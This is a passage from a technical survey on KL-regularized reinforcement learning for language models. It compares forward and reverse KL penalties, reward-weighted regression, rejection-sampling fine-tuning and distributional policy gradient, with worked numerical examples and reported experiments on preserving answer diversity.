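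This split suggests a narrower penalty, β times the KL divergence between the model's distribution over correct answers and the reference model's. The filtered target maximizes reward minus this penalty at any positive β, because a model that always answers correctly and keeps the reference proportions among correct answers incurs no penalty. With a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on competition mathematics, Huang, Yan and colleagues found that this conditional penalty preserved about as much entropy among correct answers as a standard KL penalty did, while allowing higher accuracy.

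### The dispute over reverse KL

A fully flexible model trained to the optimum reaches p* under either direction of KL, so the direction matters only when training stops short or the model cannot represent p*. Li and colleagues' claim that reverse KL is the root cause of mode collapse in reinforcement learning with verifiers therefore cannot be right without that qualification.

When β is zero, reward maximization can also be described as minimizing a forward KL, so the label "reverse KL" is less informative than it looks. With a verifier, let π⁺(y) = π(y) · v(y)/ρ be the model's own distribution restricted to correct answers. For every correct answer, log(π⁺(y)/π(y)) equals −log ρ, so the forward KL from π⁺ to π is also −log ρ, and lowering it means raising the success rate ρ. Huang, Yan and colleagues point out that this has the same gradient direction on each prompt as ordinary reward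 maximization. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, reach a similar conclusion for a wider family of divergences. At zero temperature, most of them differ only in how much weight each prompt receives, with rarely solved prompts getting more. An update that minimizes this forward KL can still lose diversity, because the target π⁺ moves with the model and is not tied to π_ref.

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) attribute the loss of diversity to the target distribution. They show that when β is small or a verifier gives equal rewards, a KL penalty in either direction tends to produce a concentrated target, so even a perfect optimizer would lose diversity. Both directions failed without rescaled rewards, but diversity improved with either one when the rewards were rescaled so that the target gives substantial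 probability to all high-reward regions.

The formula for p* doesn't support the further claim, made in an online summary of that paper, *kl collapse*, that binary rewards "structurally forbid" diversity. With equal rewards, the target is as varied among correct answers as the reference model is, though no value of β can make it more varied. To give B and C equal shares at β = 0.25, a developer would have to raise C's reward by 0.17. The dispute is therefore partly about the standard of comparison, since GX-Chen and colleagues want broad coverage of the good answers, while Kruszewski and colleagues want to preserve the reference model's proportions among them.

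Li and colleagues describe their method as an approximation to forward KL, but for numerical stability it minimizes the squared difference between two distributions over a group of sampled answers. Squared difference is symmetric, with no forward or reverse direction, so the method's advantage over GRPO cannot show that the direction of the KL was the problem.

Kruszewski and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of divergence could change either the path of training or the best model within a restricted family. They suggest testing this by training with an α-divergence that starts near forward KL and gradually moves towards reverse KL. If the final model is more diverse than one trained near reverse KL from the start, the path matters. If both end up the same, the best model within the family matters more. They left this experiment for future work. Until someone runs it, the evidence supports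 the narrower claim that reverse KL with a small β does little to stop a collapse that other parts of training set off.

### Reversing the penalty

Forward KL can enter training in two places, and papers do not always keep them apart. A developer can keep the target p* and replace reverse KL(π‖p*) with forward KL(p*‖π), which leaves the optimum unchanged for a fully flexible model. Or the developer can keep maximizing reward and replace the penalty KL(π‖π_ref) with KL(π_ref‖π). This second change gives a different optimum. Setting the derivative of the new objective to zero, with a multiplier λ that makes the probabilities sum to one, gives r(y) + β · π_ref(y)/π(y) = λ, and so

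π(y) = β · π_ref(y)/(λ − r(y)), with λ larger than every reward.

Huang, Yan and colleagues derive this formula with the current model as the reference, and *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives it with a fixed reference. For the four answers at β = 0.25, λ is 2.127.

| Penalty | A | B | C | D | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse, KL(π‖π_ref) | 0.020 | 0.653 | 0.327 | 0.00004 | 1.98 |
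| Forward, KL(π_ref‖π) | 0.111 | 0.589 | 0.294 | 0.006 | 1.88 |

B and C stay at 2:1 in both rows, so reversing the penalty adds no diversity among equally good answers. But under the reverse penalty, an answer's probability falls exponentially as its reward drops, while under the forward penalty it falls roughly in inverse proportion to the gap between its reward and the highest reward. If a reward model rates C at 1.9 instead of 2 and β is 0.01, B is 67 times as likely as C under the forward penalty and 44,000 times as likely under the reverse penalty.

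Even so, B has 98 percent of the probability under the forward penalty. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* proves that, in general, the best strategy's share under this penalty is at least 1 − ε if it has reference probability q and leads every other strategy by at least β · (1 − q)/ε. For B, with q = 0.3, a 99 percent share requires a lead of about 70β under the forward penalty, while 5.4β is enough under the reverse penalty.

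The identity with p* does not describe standard GRPO code, even when the documentation specifies a reverse-KL penalty. The code usually estimates the reverse KL for each sampled token as w − 1 − log w, where w is the token's probability under π_ref divided by its probability under π. The average of this estimate is the reverse KL, but the code differentiates it while treating the samples as fixed, which gives the gradient of the forward KL to the reference model. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared two estimators, each placed either in the reward or in the loss. Of the four combinations, only subtracting the plain log-ratio from the reward gave an unbiased gradient of the stated objective.

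Researchers disagree about whether this is a defect. In the mathematics experiments by Shah and colleagues, the unbiased version produced better models. Zhang and Ba argue that for long reasoning texts, a separate penalty at each token works better than one on the whole answer, because a whole-answer penalty also penalizes each token for all later divergence. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions with a search engine, using a slowly updated copy of the model as the reference. Average accuracy over seven datasets was 42.3 percent with a forward penalty and 36.4 percent with a reverse one. The forward penalty also kept token entropy higher for most of training. Adding an entropy term to the reverse penalty raised its accuracy to 42.5 percent, so the forward penalty's advantage probably came from its higher entropy.

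*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found the opposite on mathematics with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, where the reverse penalty did better, probably because the forward penalty kept entropy too high. Both comparisons measure accuracy, so neither shows which penalty preserves more variety among correct answers.

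## Reward-weighted regression

Reward-weighted regression is the simplest way to train towards the reward-tilted distribution. A developer draws answers from the reference model, scores them, and fine-tunes on them with the ordinary supervised loss, multiplying each answer's loss by exp(r(y)/β):

loss = −(1/N) · Σ_i exp(r(y_i)/β) · log π(y_i), with y₁ to y_N drawn from π_ref.

The whole dataset can exist before training starts, so the method needs no critic and no sampling during training.

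### Why weighting the supervised loss works

The forward KL divergence to the target splits into two sums:

KL(p*‖π) = Σ_y p*(y) · log p*(y) − Σ_y p*(y) · log π(y).

Training can change only the second sum. Substituting p*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)/Z turns it into an average over the reference model's answers:

−Σ_y p*(y) · log π(y) = −(1/Z) · E[exp(r(y)/β) · log π(y)], where y is a sample from π_ref.

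With many samples, the weighted loss is therefore Z times this quantity. For a single prompt, Z is constant, so the loss has the same minimizer as the forward KL and can be minimized without knowing Z.

For the four-answer prompt, 1,000 draws from the reference model contain about 500 A, 300 B, 150 C and 50 D. At β = 1 the answers have weights 2.72, 7.39, 7.39 and 1, which gives weighted counts of 1,359, 2,217, 1,108 and 50. A model that fits these counts answers A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.287, 0.468, 0.234 and 0.011, which is the tilted target.

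The weights are never negative, so even D gets a small push upwards whenever it appears, and it becomes rarer only because the other answers gain more. PPO and GRPO instead directly lower the probability of below-average answers. Reward-weighted regression also gives every token of an answer the same weight, so a clumsy step in a good answer gets as much credit as the rest. *Fine-tuning Flow Matching Generative Models with Intermediate Feedback* (2025) describes the same limitation in image generators, where every intermediate state gets the weight of the final image.

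Because the loss is a forward KL, a model that cannot represent the target will tend to spread out rather than drop parts of it. In *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*, Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024) argue that this is a defect because the model can put much of its probability between the target's peaks, on answers the target rates as unlikely. They argue that a model that captures the main peaks serves users better. Their concern is the quality of a typical answer, but a developer who wants to preserve several good answers may accept some weak ones in exchange.

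### From robot control to advantage weights

The idea is older than language models. Dayan and Hinton (1997), in *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, studied a procedure Hinton proposed in 1989. They connected it to expectation-maximization, a standard statistical method that alternates between weighting data and refitting a model to the weighted data, and used this connection to show circumstances in which the procedure is guaranteed to raise the average reward, even when it changes the parameters a lot in one step. Peters and Schaal (2007), in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, applied the approach to robots that receive a reward immediately after each action. They reported that the algorithm learned "without dangerous jumps in solution space", which mattered for a physical arm.

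The original method performed poorly with neural networks. *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (Peng, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) instead weighted each action by its advantage, which is its return minus the average return expected in that situation, and trained on stored past samples as well as the latest ones. The average return rose from 181 with plain reward-weighted regression to 5,067 on a simulated four-legged walker, and from 509 to 4,996 on a simulated humanoid. Removing either change noticeably hurt performance.

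The advantage matters for language models too because Z differs between prompts, although subtracting a constant from every reward on a prompt leaves that prompt's target unchanged. Without division by Z, each prompt's weight in the total loss is proportional to its Z. At β = 0.25, the four-answer prompt has Z = 1,369, while a prompt on which every answer scores 0 has Z = 1. Since both prompts share the same parameters, the second would have almost no effect on the update. Subtracting the average reward of 1.40 first reduces the four-answer prompt's Z to about 5. Another remedy is to draw several answers per prompt and divide their weights by the sum, which estimates Z. Ji and colleagues normalize this way, though they use the result in a reverse-KL loss.

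### Fine-tuning on correct answers only

With a verifier, the weight can be v(y), which is 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. The procedure is then rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which samples answers from the reference model, discards those the verifier rejects, and trains on the rest with ordinary supervised learning. The derivation above, with v(y) in place of exp(r(y)/β), shows that this minimizes forward KL to the filtered target.

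*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) connects this loss to the usual objective through a lower bound on the success rate. The published bound omits some constants. They can be restored by applying the inequality u ≥ 1 + log u to the ratio u = π(y)/π_ref(y):

success rate of π ≥ ρ_ref · (1 + average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y))),

where ρ_ref is the reference model's success rate and the average runs over its correct answers. If the verifier accepts B and C, both sides equal 0.45 when π = π_ref. At the filtered target the right side is 0.81 and the true success rate is 1, so the bound loosens as the model moves away. For a model that always answers B the true success rate is also 1, but the right side is minus infinity because C has disappeared. The supervised loss therefore penalizes a collapse that the success rate ignores.

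This protection depends on the samples coming from the reference model. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) considers the variant in which each update samples from the current model, and shows that several such algorithms raise some increasing function of the success rate ρ. Adding up the loss over correct answers follows the gradient of ρ itself, because

E[v(y) · ∇log π(y)] = Σ_y v(y) · ∇π(y) = ∇ρ.

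Filtering the current model's samples and taking small gradient steps therefore amounts to maximizing reward without a KL penalty, which does not determine the split between B and C.

Best-of-n fine-tuning is a closely related method for graded rewards. It draws n answers per prompt and trains on the highest-scoring one. With n = 4 and ties broken at random, the prompt with four possible answers would yield a training set of about 9 percent A, 61 percent B and 30 percent C. The share of A is the chance that none of the four draws is B or C, 0.55⁴, minus the negligible chance that all four are D.

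### What repetition does

Developers often repeat the procedure, sampling each round from the model that the previous round produced. Suppose every round fits its weighted samples exactly. Round one multiplies the reference probabilities by exp(r/β), round two multiplies the result by exp(r/β) again, and after k rounds the model is

π_k(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(k · r(y)/β).

This is the tilted distribution at temperature β/k. With β = 1, the four-answer example moves as follows.

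| Rounds | Equivalent β | A | B | C | D | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | reference model | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 1.40 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.287 | 0.468 | 0.234 | 0.011 | 1.69 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.130 | 0.578 | 0.289 | 0.002 | 1.87 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.052 | 0.632 | 0.316 | 0.0003 | 1.95 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.020 | 0.653 | 0.327 | 0.00004 | 1.98 |

Four rounds at β = 1 reach the β = 0.25 target, and further rounds keep lowering the effective β. Training at β = 1 until the reward stops improving would therefore end near β = 0.

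*Online Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning of Flow Matching with Wasserstein Regularization* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) proves this for flow-matching models, image generators that gradually transform noise into a picture. Training with a fixed sampler gives the original distribution times the weight. N online rounds raise the weight to the N-th power, so the distribution collapses to a single best output as N grows. The proof assumes that one output is strictly best, which rules out ties such as the one between B and C. Fan and colleagues counter the collapse with a penalty on the distance from the pretrained model.

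The drift toward maximization also occurs without exponential weights. In *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021) used the positive reward itself as the weight and proved that repeated regression reaches the maximum expected reward if the model is flexible enough to fit each round exactly. For single-step tasks, each round raises the average reward by the variance of the reward divided by its average, so progress stops only when all remaining answers have the same reward.

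They also found that an exponential transformation can change which behaviour is optimal. This can happen when scores are random. Suppose a judge always gives one answer 1.5 and gives another either 0 or 2 with equal chance. The second answer is worse on average, but at β = 0.25 its average weight is 1,491, against 403 for the first. Exponential weights favour answers that are occasionally overrated, so a noisy judge should score each answer several times, and the exponential should be applied to the average score.

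Weights of 0 and 1 don't cause this drift, because 0 and 1 stay the same when raised to any power. One exact round takes the model to the filtered target, and later exact rounds leave it there. With finite samples, the model still loses variety. If a table model refits exactly to n correct answers each round, the probability that two of its answers differ is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/n. For the 2:1 split between B and C, this probability starts at 0.44 and after five rounds averages 0.32 with 16 correct answers per round and 0.11 with four. Huang, Yan and colleagues analysed this sampling noise in self-distillation. A language model pools the noise of many prompts and probably loses variety more slowly. Sampling from the reference model every round keeps the noise from accumulating, because every sample comes from the same distribution.

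A developer who wants the current model's samples without the drift has to correct the weights. Multiplying each weight by π_ref(y)/π_t(y), where π_t is the current model, restores the original target exactly, and such importance weights are the basis of distributional policy gradient. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Advantage Regression*, apply a partial correction. They add two KL penalties to the expected advantage A(y), one with coefficient β towards the reference model and one with coefficient γ towards the current model, and obtain the weight

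w(y) = (π_ref(y)/π_t(y))^(β/(β+γ)) · exp(A(y)/(β+γ)).

If the current model is the reference tilted by exp(λ · r), one exact round changes λ to (γλ + 1)/(β + γ). With β = 0.25 and γ = 0.75, λ goes from 0 to 1, 1.75 and 2.31, and approaches 4, the target for β = 0.25. The reference penalty alone determines this limit, and the penalty towards the current model only slows the approach to it. Without the correction, λ would grow by 1 every round.

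### Effective sample size

A weighted dataset contains less information than its size suggests, since an answer with a tiny weight hardly affects the loss. The usual measure is the effective sample size,

N_eff = (Σ_i w_i)² / Σ_i w_i².

The effective sample size equals N when all weights are equal and 1 when a single answer has all the weight. With weights of 0 and 1, it equals the number of correct answers. In the four-answer example, 100 reference samples have an effective sample size of about 79 at β = 1 and 47 at β = 0.25.

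These are mild cases because the best answers are common. If rewards across the reference model's answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the effective fraction of a large sample is exp(−s²/β²). This fraction falls sharply with modest decreases in β, from 37 percent at β = s to 1.8 percent at β = s/2 and 0.01 percent at β = s/3.

Besides wasting samples, a few large weights can make training depend on whether a rare answer happens to be sampled. Suppose a fifth kind of answer, E, has a reference probability of 0.001 and a reward of 4. At β = 0.25, its target probability is 87 percent. A batch of 100 reference samples has a 90 percent chance of containing no E, and the effective sample size of such a batch, about 47, does not reveal that E is missing. If one E does appear, it holds 98.5 percent of the total weight, the effective sample size is 1.03, and the model trains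 almost entirely on one text. Peng and colleagues found that occasional very large weights can make gradients explode, so they capped the weights. A cap steadies training but lowers the target probability of the answers with the highest rewards.

Repetition helps here, so the drift is not purely a fault. Four rounds at β = 1 reach the same target as one round at β = 0.25, but each has flatter weights. In the example without E, the effective fractions are 79, 88, 95 and 98 percent. With E included, its share of the model's answers rises from 0.1 percent to 1.1, 9.5, 46 and 87 percent over the four rounds. In the first round, about 3,000 draws are needed for a 95 percent chance of seeing E. A single regression on those draws would have roughly three examples of E, while the fourth of four rounds of that size would sample it well over a thousand times. The developer has to count rounds as part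 of the temperature and stop when the intended temperature is reached.

### Two studies on language models

*Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (Hu, Tao and colleagues, 2023) compared three supervised methods with PPO on a model with 8 billion parameters. A reward model scored 100,000 training samples from existing instruction and preference datasets. The first method trained only on samples above a reward threshold. The second weighted samples by exp(r/β), with β = 5. The third, conditional alignment, wrote the score into the prompt during training and asked for a high score at test time. GPT-4 then rated one answer to each of 160 prompts from 1 to 10.

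| Method | GPT-4 rating | A100 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised starting model | 6.45 | not reported |
| Filtering | 6.05 | 27.5 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 5.62 | 64 |
| Conditional alignment | 7.06 | 65 |
| PPO | 7.02 | 730 |

Reward-weighted regression came last, including with human raters, but this setup hardly tested the method. The team standardized the rewards to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and most fell between −2.5 and 2.5, so at β = 5 most weights lay between 0.61 and 1.65. If the rewards were roughly normal, the effective sample size was about 96 percent of the data. The model was in effect imitating the whole collection, which drew on preference pairs and so probably included responses that people had rejected. The samples also did not come from the reference model, so the target was a tilted version of the collection's distribution instead of the reference model's.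 The raters favored rich content, and in one published example the regression model answered a question about automation and jobs with two words, "Technological progress".

He and colleagues went to the other extreme, using fresh samples and very sharp weights. They trained Qwen2-7B on summarization, helpfulness and harmlessness, with scores from the larger Qwen2-72B-Instruct. GPT-4-Turbo compared each trained model's answers with the reference model's on 1,000 test prompts per task, and they averaged the win rates over three runs. The methods tested included PPO, repeated best-of-n fine-tuning, and REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), a policy-gradient method simpler than PPO that uses the average score of the other samples as its baseline.

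| Method | Summaries, win % | Helpfulness, win % | Harmlessness, win % | Summary length, characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct Advantage Regression | 98.3 | 92.7 | 85.8 | 250 |
| Repeated best-of-n | 98.1 | 88.3 | 84.4 | 409 |
| RLOO | 80.2 | 88.3 | 84.6 | 162 |
| PPO | 65.9 | 72.9 | 82.2 | 146 |

Regression had the highest win rate on every task, although on summaries it only tied with best-of-n, while writing shorter texts. PPO's low scores may partly reflect poor tuning, since on two of the three tasks it did worse than direct preference optimization, which learns from a fixed dataset of answer pairs without any sampling. A second experiment started from Qwen2-7B-Instruct and used a stronger reward model. On MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions that GPT-4 grades out of 10, the starting model scored 8.400, RLOO 8.502 and regression 8.526 (8.572 in the paper's text). The standard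 deviations were about 0.07, so the RLOO and regression scores are indistinguishable.

The settings that worked best are far from sampling in proportion to reward. On helpfulness, the best total penalty β + γ was 0.05, with a tenth of it on the reference model, while the advantages were standardized and the weights capped at 20. Leaving aside the reference correction, an answer only 0.15 standard deviations above average already reaches the cap, and one 0.15 below average gets a weight of 0.05, which is 400 times smaller. In practice this amounts to keeping above-average answers and discarding the rest. Without the cap, training would settle at a distribution with a temperature of 0.005 standard deviations, where the reference proportions matter only between answers with nearly equal rewards. Giving the reference model a larger share of the penalty produced shorter answers and lower win rates.

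Both studies measured quality. Hu and colleagues scored one greedy answer per prompt, generated by always choosing the most likely next token. Neither that score nor a win rate against the reference model can show how many good answers the model still produces.

### When reference samples are enough

Reward-weighted regression is a sound choice when the reference model already produces the wanted answers fairly often and the developer wants only a moderate tilt. The developer can easily estimate in advance how many draws are needed. An answer with reference probability q is missing from N draws with probability (1 − q)^N. For C, where q is 0.15, this is 7 percent with 16 draws and 0.003 percent with 64. For a verifier task, the q of a particular method is the success rate times the share of correct answers that use that method. If the model solves a problem half the time and one correct solution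 in fifty uses an unusual method, q is 0.01, and about 300 draws give a 95 percent chance of including that method.

If the reference model solves a problem once in ten thousand attempts, a 95% chance of sampling at least one correct answer takes about 30,000 draws. Sampling a route that appears in only 2% of correct answers would take 1.5 million. When a batch contains only wrong answers, 0/1 weights make the loss zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. With exponential weights and per-prompt normalization, it learns to imitate the wrong answers, since their equal weights still sum to one. With a verifier, repeated rounds do not help until the first success, unless training on easier prompts raises the success rate on the hard one. With graded rewards, they can help sooner, because partly good answers can lead the model towards better ones. If the reference model almost never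 produces the answers that matter, the samples have to come from a model that does, with importance weights to keep the target fixed.

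## Distributional policy gradient and the choice of divergence

Distributional policy gradient (DPG) keeps the target fixed while the model that generates the training samples improves. Like reward-weighted regression, it minimizes the forward KL to the target, but it corrects each answer's weight for the probability that the sampling model produced it. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman, 2019) introduced the method on binary strings, and Khalifa and colleagues adapted it to pretrained language models a year later. Later versions replace the forward KL with other divergences.

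### The algorithm

Let P(y) be the unnormalized target, for example π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β), so that p*(y) = P(y)/Z. The gradient of the forward KL is an average over the target's samples, which the developer cannot draw. Importance sampling turns it into an average over samples from a proposal distribution q:

−∇KL(p*‖π) = Σ_y p*(y) · ∇log π(y) = (1/Z) · E[(P(y)/q(y)) · ∇log π(y)], where y is a sample from q.

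This holds for any q that gives nonzero probability to every answer that the target does. For a single prompt, the factor 1/Z only rescales the learning rate. The version by Khalifa and colleagues runs as follows.

1. Start with both the trained model π and the proposal q equal to the reference model.
2. Draw a batch of answers from q.
3. For each answer, compute P(y) from its reference probability and its reward, and divide by q(y) to get the importance weight.
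4. Move the parameters along ∇log π(y), multiplied by the weight.
5. Average the weights in the batch. On average this equals Z, and a running average over all batches so far gives a steadier estimate.
6. Estimate the forward KL from the target to π and from the target to q. If π is closer, copy π into q. Return to step 2.

While q is still the reference model, the weight is exp(r(y)/β) and DPG is the same as reward-weighted regression. The methods differ once q changes. Repeated regression tilts the model further in every round, whereas the numerator of the DPG weight always contains π_ref, so the target stays fixed. Once q matches the β = 1 target for the four-answer prompt, every answer has weight Z = 4.73, and further training does not change the model on average.

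A better proposal matters most for rare answers. In the earlier example at β = 0.25, the rare answer E appears about once in a thousand draws from the reference model and has a normalized weight (p*/q) of 870. Once q produces E a tenth of the time, the weight is 8.7 and almost every batch of 100 contains several examples. Khalifa and colleagues tested the replacement step by requiring GPT-2 to use a word that originally appeared in about 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000 texts. Training converged faster when the proposal was updated than when it was kept fixed, and the advantage was larger for rarer words. Using a different distance measure in step 6 made little difference.

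In step 6, log Z appears in both KL estimates and cancels, so the trained model is closer to the target exactly when the average of (P(y)/q(y)) · log(π(y)/q(y)) is positive. This means that π gives the weighted samples a higher likelihood than q does. Parshakova and colleagues fitted their target to a dataset, so they made this comparison on held-out data. A developer who starts from a reward has no such data, so Khalifa's version uses the batch it has just trained on, which somewhat favours π.

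If π has almost stopped producing C and the batch happens to contain no C, the test also fails to detect this, and the new proposal will rarely produce C either. Drawing a tenth of every batch from the reference model would guard against this. It would also cap each weight at 10 · exp(r(y)/β), because q(y) would be at least a tenth of π_ref(y).

The alternative is to sample from the current model at every step. Parshakova and colleagues tried this first, but training had difficulty converging, probably in part because the sampling distribution kept changing. A baseline removes much of the noise in this on-policy version, and later work returned to on-policy sampling.

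### One update, and the role of the −1

With q = π, dividing by Z and subtracting 1 gives each sampled answer the coefficient p*(y)/π(y) − 1. The coefficient is positive for answers the model produces less often than the target does, and negative for those it produces more often. The example below shows one update for the four-answer prompt at β = 1, starting from the reference model.

| Answer | π before | p* | Coefficient p*/π − 1 | Average push p* − π | π after |
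|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | 0.287 | −0.43 | −0.213 | 0.416 |
| B | 0.300 | 0.468 | +0.56 | +0.168 | 0.366 |
| C | 0.150 | 0.234 | +0.56 | +0.084 | 0.168 |
| D | 0.050 | 0.011 | −0.79 | −0.039 | 0.050 |

The last two columns assume a table model with one adjustable score per answer, exact averages and a learning rate of 1. Each answer's score changes by p* − π, which is its coefficient times the probability of sampling it. The step lowers the forward KL from 0.137 to 0.070, so the updated π would become the new proposal.

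B and C have the same coefficient, but the model samples B twice as often, so the ratio of B's probability to C's rises from 2 to about 2.2. In the next step, B's coefficient is +0.28 and C's is +0.39, which pulls the ratio back towards 2. Reward maximization without a penalty does not correct the ratio, because it gives B and C equal credit however far apart their probabilities are. This is how B became 19 times as likely as C in the earlier table model.

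The −1 is a baseline. Subtracting a constant from every coefficient doesn't change the average gradient, because the average of ∇log π(y) over the model's own answers is Σ_y ∇π(y), which is 0 since the probabilities always sum to 1. But in the table model, the baseline cuts the variance of a single-draw gradient from 0.93 to 0.11. Without it, the coefficients are 0.57, 1.56, 1.56 and 0.21, all positive. Half of all draws are A, and each would raise A's probability even though the model already overproduces it.

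The baseline has its largest effect at the end of training. When π equals p*, every coefficient without a baseline is 1, so each batch still reinforces whatever samples it contains. Subtracting the baseline makes every coefficient 0, and the updates stop. Noise from the model's own samples can lower entropy even without a reward signal, so the baseline can help preserve diversity as well as speed up training.

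Korbak and colleagues added a baseline to DPG in 2022. They used the fact that the average of P(y)/π(y) over the model's answers is Σ_y P(y) = Z for any model π. PPO and GRPO have to re-estimate their average reward as the model changes, but Z stays fixed, so DPG can estimate it from samples pooled across all of training. The same fact shows that DPG is not reward maximization with P/π as the reward, because no change to the model can raise an average that is always Z.

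When the samples come from a proposal, the baseline becomes Z · π(y)/q(y), and the whole coefficient, divided by Z, is

(p*(y) − π(y))/q(y).

The coefficient's sign depends only on whether the model underproduces or overproduces the answer, while q sets its scale. Its average absolute value is the sum of the absolute differences in probability between π and p*, or twice their total variation distance. A developer can therefore use it to track progress without extra computation. For the four answers, the average starts at 0.50, which means that a quarter of the probability must move between answers for π to match p*.

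### A separate Z for every prompt

The derivation so far covers one prompt, or a model that writes text without any prompt. A model that answers many questions needs a target p*_x and a normalizing constant Z_x for each prompt x. Omitting Z_x would give each prompt a weight proportional to its Z_x, as in reward-weighted regression. Kruszewski and colleagues write the conditional update as an average over prompts and answers of

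(p*_x(y)/π(y|x) − 1) · ∇log π(y|x).

With a verifier, Z_x is the reference model's success rate, so the developer can estimate it before training and reuse it throughout. If the verifier accepts B and C, Z_x is 0.45, and the initial coefficients are +1.22 for the two correct answers and −1 for the two wrong ones. On a problem that the reference model solves once in ten thousand attempts, the first correct answer has a coefficient of 9,999. One such sample can dominate a batch, so practical versions clip the coefficients.

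Errors in estimating Z_x do limited harm under the forward KL. An estimate twice the true value halves the first term of every coefficient. Because the −1 averages out, this also halves the average gradient, so the prompt gets half the weight it should, but a fully flexible model still reaches the same target. An estimate of zero, which is often the result for hard problems, is worse because it leaves the coefficient undefined. Once the trained model solves the problem more often, averaging π_ref(y|x) · v(y)/π(y|x) over its own answers also gives an estimate of Z_x.

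If this method trains repeatedly on a fixed set of reference samples instead of drawing new ones from π, it becomes rejection-sampling fine-tuning. The conditional version therefore extends filtering by drawing samples from a model that is getting better at the task.

### Early experiments

Parshakova and colleagues tested whether DPG could match training on exact samples. They generated random binary strings of length 30 that had to contain a given pattern, fitted an unnormalized target to a small training set, and trained a recurrent network towards that target. Rejection sampling could draw exactly from this target, so they also trained a network on exact samples for comparison. At every training set size, DPG's loss on test strings was within 2 percent of that network's. With 500 training strings, the DPG model produced the pattern about 280 times as often as a network trained directly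 on the same strings. This showed that the update works when the target is easy to sample, although exact sampling makes DPG unnecessary for such targets.

Khalifa and colleagues moved to GPT-2 and to conditions that every text had to meet. Their 17 tasks required a particular word, a word from a topic list, or a particular verdict from a classifier. DPG aimed at the reference model filtered by the condition, and they compared it with three kinds of reward maximization:

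- REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, with the condition as the reward. It satisfied the condition early in training but moved far from GPT-2 and produced repetitive text.
- REINFORCE with the unnormalized target P(y) as the reward. On a task that asked for very positive text, all 10,000 samples were the same sentence.
- PPO with a KL penalty. It met the conditions slightly more often than DPG, but its samples were less diverse and training was much less stable. On the same task, two sentences made up 80 percent of the 10,000 samples.

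The second result shows why DPG divides by π(y). Maximizing P(y) would make the model always produce the text with the highest target probability, which is B in the four-answer example. Dividing by π(y) reduces an answer's weight in the update as the model produces it more often, so the model learns to produce each answer at its target frequency.

The comparison with PPO is harder to interpret because the two runs differed in target, divergence and algorithm. DPG's target was the filtered distribution, while PPO's penalty implied a reward-tilted target that still gives some probability to texts that fail the condition. The results cannot show which of these differences preserved the diversity.

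After 30,000 steps of DPG, the share of texts that met the conditions was still rising but had not reached the target of 100 percent. To look for the cause, the team drew a million texts from GPT-2, kept the 4,600 that contained the word "amazing", and fine-tuned on most of them in the ordinary way. The model with the lowest validation loss used the word in only 56 percent of its texts, and further training led to overfitting. So training on exact samples from the target distribution didn't solve the problem either. But with so few training texts, the cause could be a limit of the model or a shortage of data.

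The results for averages were similar. A version of GPT-2 trained on Wikipedia biographies wrote about women 7 percent of the time. With a target of 50 percent, DPG raised this to about 36 percent. In another run, Khalifa and colleagues set targets for four averages at once.

| Subject of biography | Requested | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 40% | 1.5% | 20% |
| Art | 40% | about 10% | 32% |
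| Business | 10% | 10.9% | 10.2% |
| Sports | 10% | 19.5% | 11.9% |

Every share ended between its starting value and the requested one. Science reached only half of its requested share, though the paper describes the results as close to the goals. The target distribution has approximately the requested averages by construction, so most of the shortfall must arise in training. When the conditions were combined, so that every biography had to be about a scientist and half of them about women, the shares reached only 75 and 29 percent.

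Korbak and colleagues repeated this kind of experiment with the baseline added, on ten tasks with a 117-million-parameter GPT-2. The baseline lowered the variance of the gradient, and the trained models came closer to their targets. The gain was clearest with small batches. In the task that required the word "amazing", DPG with a baseline needed a million samples before half of its texts contained the word when the batch size was 256, and four million when it was 2,048. Without the baseline, DPG with batches of 256 never reached half.

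The same experiments addressed catastrophic forgetting, in which fine-tuning destroys what the original model could do. In an extreme case, a model avoids toxic text by repeating one harmless but meaningless string. REINFORCE quickly met the conditions and lost much of the original model's diversity. PPO with a KL penalty limited how far the model moved, but diversity still dropped and training was unstable. DPG stayed closer to the original. These results explain why the field became interested in explicit targets, but they are now mainly of historical interest because the models were tiny, some rewards only checked for one word, and PPO's result depends partly on the chosen β.

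### Other divergences

In DPG, the forward KL enters only through the coefficient of each answer. Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, derived the corresponding coefficient for a whole family of divergences. For any convex function f with f(1) = 0, the f-divergence between the model and the target is

D_f(π‖p*) = Σ_y p*(y) · f(π(y)/p*(y)).

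Differentiating a term of this sum gives f′(π(y)/p*(y)) · ∇π(y), because the p*(y) in front cancels the one in the denominator. Since ∇π(y) = π(y) · ∇log π(y), the result is

−∇D_f(π‖p*) = E[−f′(π(y)/p*(y)) · ∇log π(y)], where y is a sample from π.

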